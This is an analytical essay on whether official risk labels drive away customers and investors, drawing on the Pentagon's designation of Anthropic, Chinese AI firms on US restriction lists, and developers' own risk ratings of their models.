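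The judges also disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted. The D.C. Circuit found no causal link between Anthropic's public statements and the designation, because the Pentagon had kept doing business with the company through years of such statements and acted only when contract talks failed. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer criticises the majority's use of the evidence, noting that Anthropic had already resolved the refusals the court cited and that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude after delivery.

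Anthropic needed to win both cases to be free of the label, but won only one. As of late November, the full D.C. Circuit had apparently not decided whether to grant the rehearing Anthropic requested on 13 October. Such petitions usually fail, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks this one has a better chance than most, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it.

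### Whose conduct changed?

Fortune (2026) reports that by mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, and that it wanted several suppliers in future instead of one. Since Pentagon officials were following an order, this is evidence that the ban worked, but not that the label itself deterred anyone.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have given up either exception, although doing so would probably get the designation lifted. The designation puts pressure on the company to remove some precautions, unlike OSHA's press releases and the mine-safety disclosures, which pushed companies to take more.

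The former officials warned that other developers would hesitate to set limits on how the military uses their models. OpenAI still published its limits in July, four months after the designation, which suggests that the effect isn't overwhelming. A smaller company that depended on defence contracts might be more cautious.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has continued to defend the label. On 20 November he said that Anthropic's terms forbid weapons development and battlefield management, so contractors who build weapons can't use its software for their work. Those restrictions are broader than the two exceptions Anthropic describes. In May he had treated Anthropic's Mythos model as a separate matter because the whole government was interested in its ability to find and fix security flaws. The label evidently doesn't mean that officials think Anthropic's models are bad.

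### The losses that Anthropic predicted

Anthropic sued on 9 March, and three of its executives filed statements about the damage. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, estimated that the government's actions could cut the company's 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. A Reuters report in The Standard lists the losses he and his colleagues described. The last column of the table is a judgement about each case, since the customers' full reasons aren't public.

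| Reported effect | Amount | Was the customer obeying a ban? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of existing and expected Pentagon contracts | Over $150 million a year | Yes |
| Possible loss of most or all public-sector revenue if defence contractors cut ties | Over $500 million a year | Partly |
| A partner switched to a rival's model for a project at the Food and Drug Administration | Over $100 million of expected sales | Possibly, because Trump's order covered every agency |
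| Disrupted negotiations with financial institutions | About $180 million | Unclear |
| A paused contract | $15 million | Unclear |
| A financial technology company halved its contract | $5 million | Apparently not |

The smallest loss in the table, from a financial technology company, is the best evidence of stigma. The company blamed the "situation" with the Pentagon for its unwillingness to spend more, and nothing suggests that the law required it to spend less. But it may have worried that Anthropic would be a weaker supplier after losing government business, or that the ban would spread. Those worries would have remained even if the Pentagon had imposed the same restrictions without calling Anthropic a risk.

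More than 100 business customers also contacted Anthropic to express fear or confusion about the consequences of dealing with it. Some customers asked for new rights to cancel their contracts. A cancellation clause costs Anthropic nothing immediately, but it makes future revenue less certain, and a lender might charge more for that reason. Counting these enquiries or clauses as lost sales would exaggerate the damage.

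The executives made these statements under oath, which is a reason to believe the individual facts. But a company asking a court to suspend a government order has to show that it will otherwise suffer harm that money can't later repair. Anthropic therefore had a reason to report the customers who hesitated, but not those who signed as planned. A judge couldn't tell how unusual these losses were without knowing how many contracts usually stall in two weeks.

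Rao's estimate also depended on how customers would interpret the ban. He said he had adjusted it for the chance that each customer would take "a maximal reading" and assume the broadest possible restrictions. That was sensible in early March, when Hegseth's announcement was ten days old, but the estimate became less reliable after Lin ruled against the government and lawyers explained that the remaining designation covers only work for the Pentagon.

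Customers still had to work out what counted as such work. The National Law Review asks whether a contractor may use a Claude-powered accounting tool that indirectly supports a defence contract. Some contractors may find it easier to remove Anthropic's products altogether. That would be more than the law requires, but they would be doing it to save on legal advice rather than out of distrust.

### Revenue grew anyway

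In March, Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, called the designation a nightmare for Anthropic and expected businesses to pause their projects with it (Estrada, 2026, *Can Anthropic’s CFO sell Wall Street on an AI firm*). Businesses did not generally pull back. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*). *Anthropic IPO* (Financial Express) gives $11.56 billion for the second quarter and $16.96 billion for the third. First-quarter revenue was therefore about $4.7 billion, so quarterly revenue more than tripled in the six months after the designation.

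These totals rule out the prediction that most businesses would stop buying from Anthropic, but smaller effects would be hard to detect in them. Losing the whole $150 million a year from the Pentagon would cut Anthropic's revenue by less than $40 million a quarter, or about 0.2% of its third-quarter revenue. Losing all $500 million a year of public-sector revenue would cut it by only 0.7%.

The same figures are also consistent with a much larger loss. Anthropic earned about $33.3 billion in the first nine months of the year. If it would have earned $36.3 billion without the designation, it lost $3 billion, and Rao's prediction of a loss of multiple billions came true. The accounts would still show a company growing extremely fast.

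The growth had causes independent of the designation, above all better models and rapidly rising demand for AI that writes software. The designation may also have brought in some customers. Harris and Cho report that public use of Claude surged after the dispute began, while contractors became more cautious. Some of the new users probably admired Anthropic's position, and others probably heard about Claude for the first time. If so, the total combines losses among contractors with gains among the public.

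Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from about 140% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. The designation is a poor explanation for the slowdown, because it was already in force during the faster quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks growth will probably pick up again in the fourth.

The government restricted Anthropic in a second way that year. On 12 June the Commerce Department reportedly imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic disabled both for all customers to be sure of complying, and the department lifted the controls on 30 June. Customers who became nervous about Anthropic that summer might have been reacting to this interruption, which affected even those who had never worked for the Pentagon.

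Comparing Anthropic with another firm cannot separate these influences. OpenAI is the most similar company, but it reached its own agreement with the Pentagon in the same weeks and was well placed to win the business that Anthropic lost, so the comparison would exaggerate the damage to Anthropic. Google and xAI are poor comparisons too, because they also gained access to the military's classified systems.

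Anthropic's customer records would support a better comparison. Researchers could match defence contractors with similar companies that do no federal work, then track what each group spends on Claude. If the contractors' spending rose by 20% while the others' rose by 60%, the contractors would be spending 25% less than if their spending had grown at the same rate as the others'. That figure would include the combined effect of the ban, the cost of checking and any stigma. Comparing the contractors' spending on Claude for defence projects with their spending on it for private projects could separate the effect of the ban from the rest.

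### What the prospectus and share price add

Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, which created two new kinds of evidence. The first is its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) quotes its warning that the company "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" because of the government's actions. Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) reports a further warning that customers could delay purchases, buy elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts, even if Anthropic wins in court.

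This sounds like what the executives said in March, but the company had a different motive for saying it. A company selling shares wants investors to be optimistic, but it also wants to be able to say it warned them if something goes wrong, so it lists a wide range of risks. Anthropic's list takes up about 94 of roughly 300 pages and includes human extinction. The warnings about customers are plausible, but they describe what could happen and don't quantify the sales already lost.

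The second kind of evidence is the share price. The D.C. Circuit had already used an earlier version of this evidence, Anthropic's valuation. When Anthropic argued that the designation "branded" it as a threat, the judges were sceptical because its valuation had reportedly risen to more than $900 billion. It had been about $380 billion shortly before the designation. But the valuation might have risen further without the label, and the argument from revenue has the same weakness.

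In their other reply, on the definition of stigma, the judges reasoned that the Pentagon could have ended its contract with Anthropic in the ordinary way while stating the same security concerns, and that this would have hurt the company's reputation just as much. If so, the damage comes from the government's accusation, and the official category adds nothing. The argument is persuasive for customers who followed the dispute closely, but less so for a purchasing manager who has never read about it and has to state on a form whether any supplier is a designated risk.

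Anthropic sold its shares for $83 in the initial offering, and they began trading on 19 November. They opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17. The next day Michael said on television that the company was "definitely" a supply chain risk, and the shares fell towards $83 before the market opened. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, complained about the timing.

There are several reasons to doubt that the interview caused the fall in Anthropic's shares. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Shares Fall 6% Pre-Market After Historic Nasdaq Debut* reports that they had already dropped about 6% by 4:19 that morning in New York. The interview probably took place after that. Technology shares were falling around the world, and Japan's main share index had lost more than 4%. Investors also learned almost nothing from Michael, because he was repeating a position that the Pentagon had held for eight months and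 that an appeals court had confirmed in September.

An event study couldn't settle the matter either, because it needs months of earlier returns and Anthropic's shares had traded for one day. On 24 November they fell below their $83 IPO price. The analysts quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* discussed an expensive offer price and a possible slowdown in data-centre construction, but didn't mention the Pentagon.

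The D.C. Circuit's decision on the rehearing will be a better event to study because it has a definite date and its outcome is uncertain, but the effect might be too small to detect. Suppose the designation reduces Anthropic's value by 2%, and investors think there is an even chance that the courts will remove it. Removing the designation would then raise the share price by about 1%. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, that is $15 billion, but newly listed shares often move by several percent a day for no obvious reason.

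The case so far suggests that a company whose product is in great demand can grow very quickly despite a hostile government label. But the case is weak evidence of how customers would treat a developer on New York's register, because registration does not accuse the developer of anything or ban anyone from using its models.

### Chinese AI companies on American lists

The United States has several lists of Chinese companies, and they forbid different things:

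| List | Run by | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Commerce Department | Nobody may supply the company with American goods, software or technology covered by export rules without a licence |
| Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies List | Treasury | Americans may not buy or sell the company's publicly traded shares or bonds |
| Chinese military companies list, known as the 1260H list | Pentagon | The Pentagon may not sign contracts with the company from June 2026, or buy products containing its goods from June 2027 |

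The first list restricts a company's suppliers, the second restricts its investors, and the third restricts a customer, so only the third resembles the Anthropic designation. None of the three generally forbids private businesses from buying what the company sells.

In October 2019, the US Commerce Department added SenseTime, which develops facial-recognition software, to its Entity List, accusing it and several other Chinese companies of helping to repress Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. SenseTime said that the restrictions covered only one subsidiary, Beijing SenseTime. The group's revenue rose from about 3.0 billion yuan in 2019 to 3.4 billion in 2020 and 4.7 billion in 2021. Most of its customers were in China, where an American accusation may matter little and officials had good reason to support the company.

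The Treasury added SenseTime to its own list on 10 December 2021, just before the company was due to price its first public share sale in Hong Kong. SenseTime postponed the sale, excluded American buyers and tried again ten days later. It sold all 1.5 billion shares it had originally planned to sell, at HK$3.85 each, the bottom of the original price range. The middle of that range would have raised roughly $750 million, about $13 million more than SenseTime received.

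The ban changed who owned SenseTime more than how much money the company could raise. Other investors took the Americans' place. Investors who had committed in advance, several of them backed by the Chinese state, raised their combined purchase from about $450 million to $512 million. The shares started trading 13 days late and closed 7% higher on the first day.

SenseTime did worse afterwards. Its revenue fell by 19% in 2022, and its shares lost almost half their value in one day that June, when a ban on sales by early investors expired. The lists probably don't explain the timing of either fall. Chinese cities were spending less on surveillance systems, and many businesses had closed during pandemic lockdowns.

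Megvii, a competitor added to the Entity List on the same day in 2019, never went public. Its application to list shares in Hong Kong lapsed in early 2020, and it withdrew another in Shanghai in 2024. The two companies were in the same business and had the same label but opposite results, so it is risky to draw conclusions from either one.

The Commerce Department put Zhipu, which develops the GLM language models, on the Entity List in January 2025 for allegedly helping to modernise China's military. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis and that it expected no substantial effect on its business. Within about two months it had raised more than 1 billion yuan from investors that included funds owned by Chinese cities. Its revenue for the first half of 2025 was about 191 million yuan, more than four times that of a year earlier.

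In January 2026 Zhipu sold shares in Hong Kong, one day before MiniMax, another Chinese developer, which wasn't on the Entity List. The two make an unusually close pair:

| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| On the Entity List at the time | Yes | No |
| Money raised | About HK$4.3 billion | About HK$4.8 billion |
| First-day change in share price | +13% | +109% |

The label probably doesn't explain the very large gap between MiniMax's and Zhipu's first-day share gains. MiniMax sold mainly to consumers outside China, while Zhipu sold mainly to Chinese businesses and public bodies, so their prospects were quite different. A big first-day rise also means that the company could have charged more for its shares, and the two companies raised similar amounts. Zhipu's shares rose several-fold over the following weeks, which would be strange if investors were avoiding them.

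The Entity List should matter most for suppliers, but Zhipu was listed after the United States began limiting sales of the most advanced AI chips to all of China in October 2022. Unlisted Chinese developers therefore have trouble buying those chips too. In January 2026 Zhipu said that it had trained an image model entirely on chips from Huawei, a Chinese company. The listing may have sped up Zhipu's move to Chinese chips, but any Chinese developer had a reason to do the same.

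American suppliers have cut off more Chinese customers than the lists require. In a 2024 paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Matteo Crosignani and colleagues found that after export controls hit one of a supplier's Chinese customers, the supplier became more likely to end relations with its other Chinese customers, including ones the controls didn't target. The affected suppliers lost about $130 billion of market value in total. This is good evidence that avoidance can spread beyond the companies a government names, though the suppliers may have been anticipating further controls rather than reacting to a stigma.

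The 1260H list comes closest to being only a label, because companies added to it in January 2025 faced few immediate restrictions. The Pentagon added Tencent, which runs China's most popular messaging service and also develops AI models, on 6 January. Tencent's shares fell by about 7% the next day, reducing its market value by more than $30 billion, while the Hong Kong market fell by about 1%. The Pentagon bought little, if anything, from Tencent, so the coming ban on contracts can't explain much of the fall in its shares.

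Investors may instead have feared that the Treasury would add Tencent to its own list and force Americans to sell their shares in the company. The fear was reasonable, because this had nearly happened to other companies. By the middle of February, Tencent's shares had more than recovered, helped by a general rise in Chinese technology shares after the developer DeepSeek impressed investors with a cheap and capable model. Investors seem to have worried about the label mainly because it suggested that the government might take further action.

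### When developers label their own models

Some developers assign official risk levels to their own models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for dangerous capabilities, has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes an obstacle to large-scale attacks. It reaches Critical if it can, for example, find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. High models need strong safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

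OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 7 August it said it couldn't rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, and it paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet tighter controls, as Reuters reported at the time. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model was its first to reach Critical.

OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later. A limited set of organisations got it first, and OpenAI said paying ChatGPT users and business customers would follow within days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would have the full cyber capabilities. The Critical level therefore came with restrictions on what most people could do with Astra, but it didn't keep the model off the market. OpenAI might have restricted a model this capable whatever level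 it had assigned.

No published study seems to have isolated the effect of such a label on customers or investors. OpenAI has no publicly traded shares, although it may list them in 2027, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade*. The label and the product also arrived in the same week, so any rise in sales could be because customers wanted a better model.

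A high risk level could attract customers. A company that calls its model dangerously good at hacking is also claiming that the model is very good at understanding software, which appeals to programmers. A bank gets no such benefit from recording that a loan is unusually risky. This appeal gives AI developers less reason to hide a high level, but it also means that investors can't treat the announcement as purely bad news.

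The level hurts a developer more when the developer has to withhold the model. In June, businesses that had built their work around Anthropic's Fable 5 suddenly had to use something else, which gives some idea of how withholding a model could affect customers. A self-imposed limit on hacking requests is much milder because most customers never make such requests.

The clearest test would be for a developer to reclassify a model already on sale without changing its abilities, price or safeguards. Researchers could then compare the change in its use after the announcement with the change for similar models that were not reclassified. If customers left, the new label would be the most likely reason, although some might be responding to the evidence behind it.
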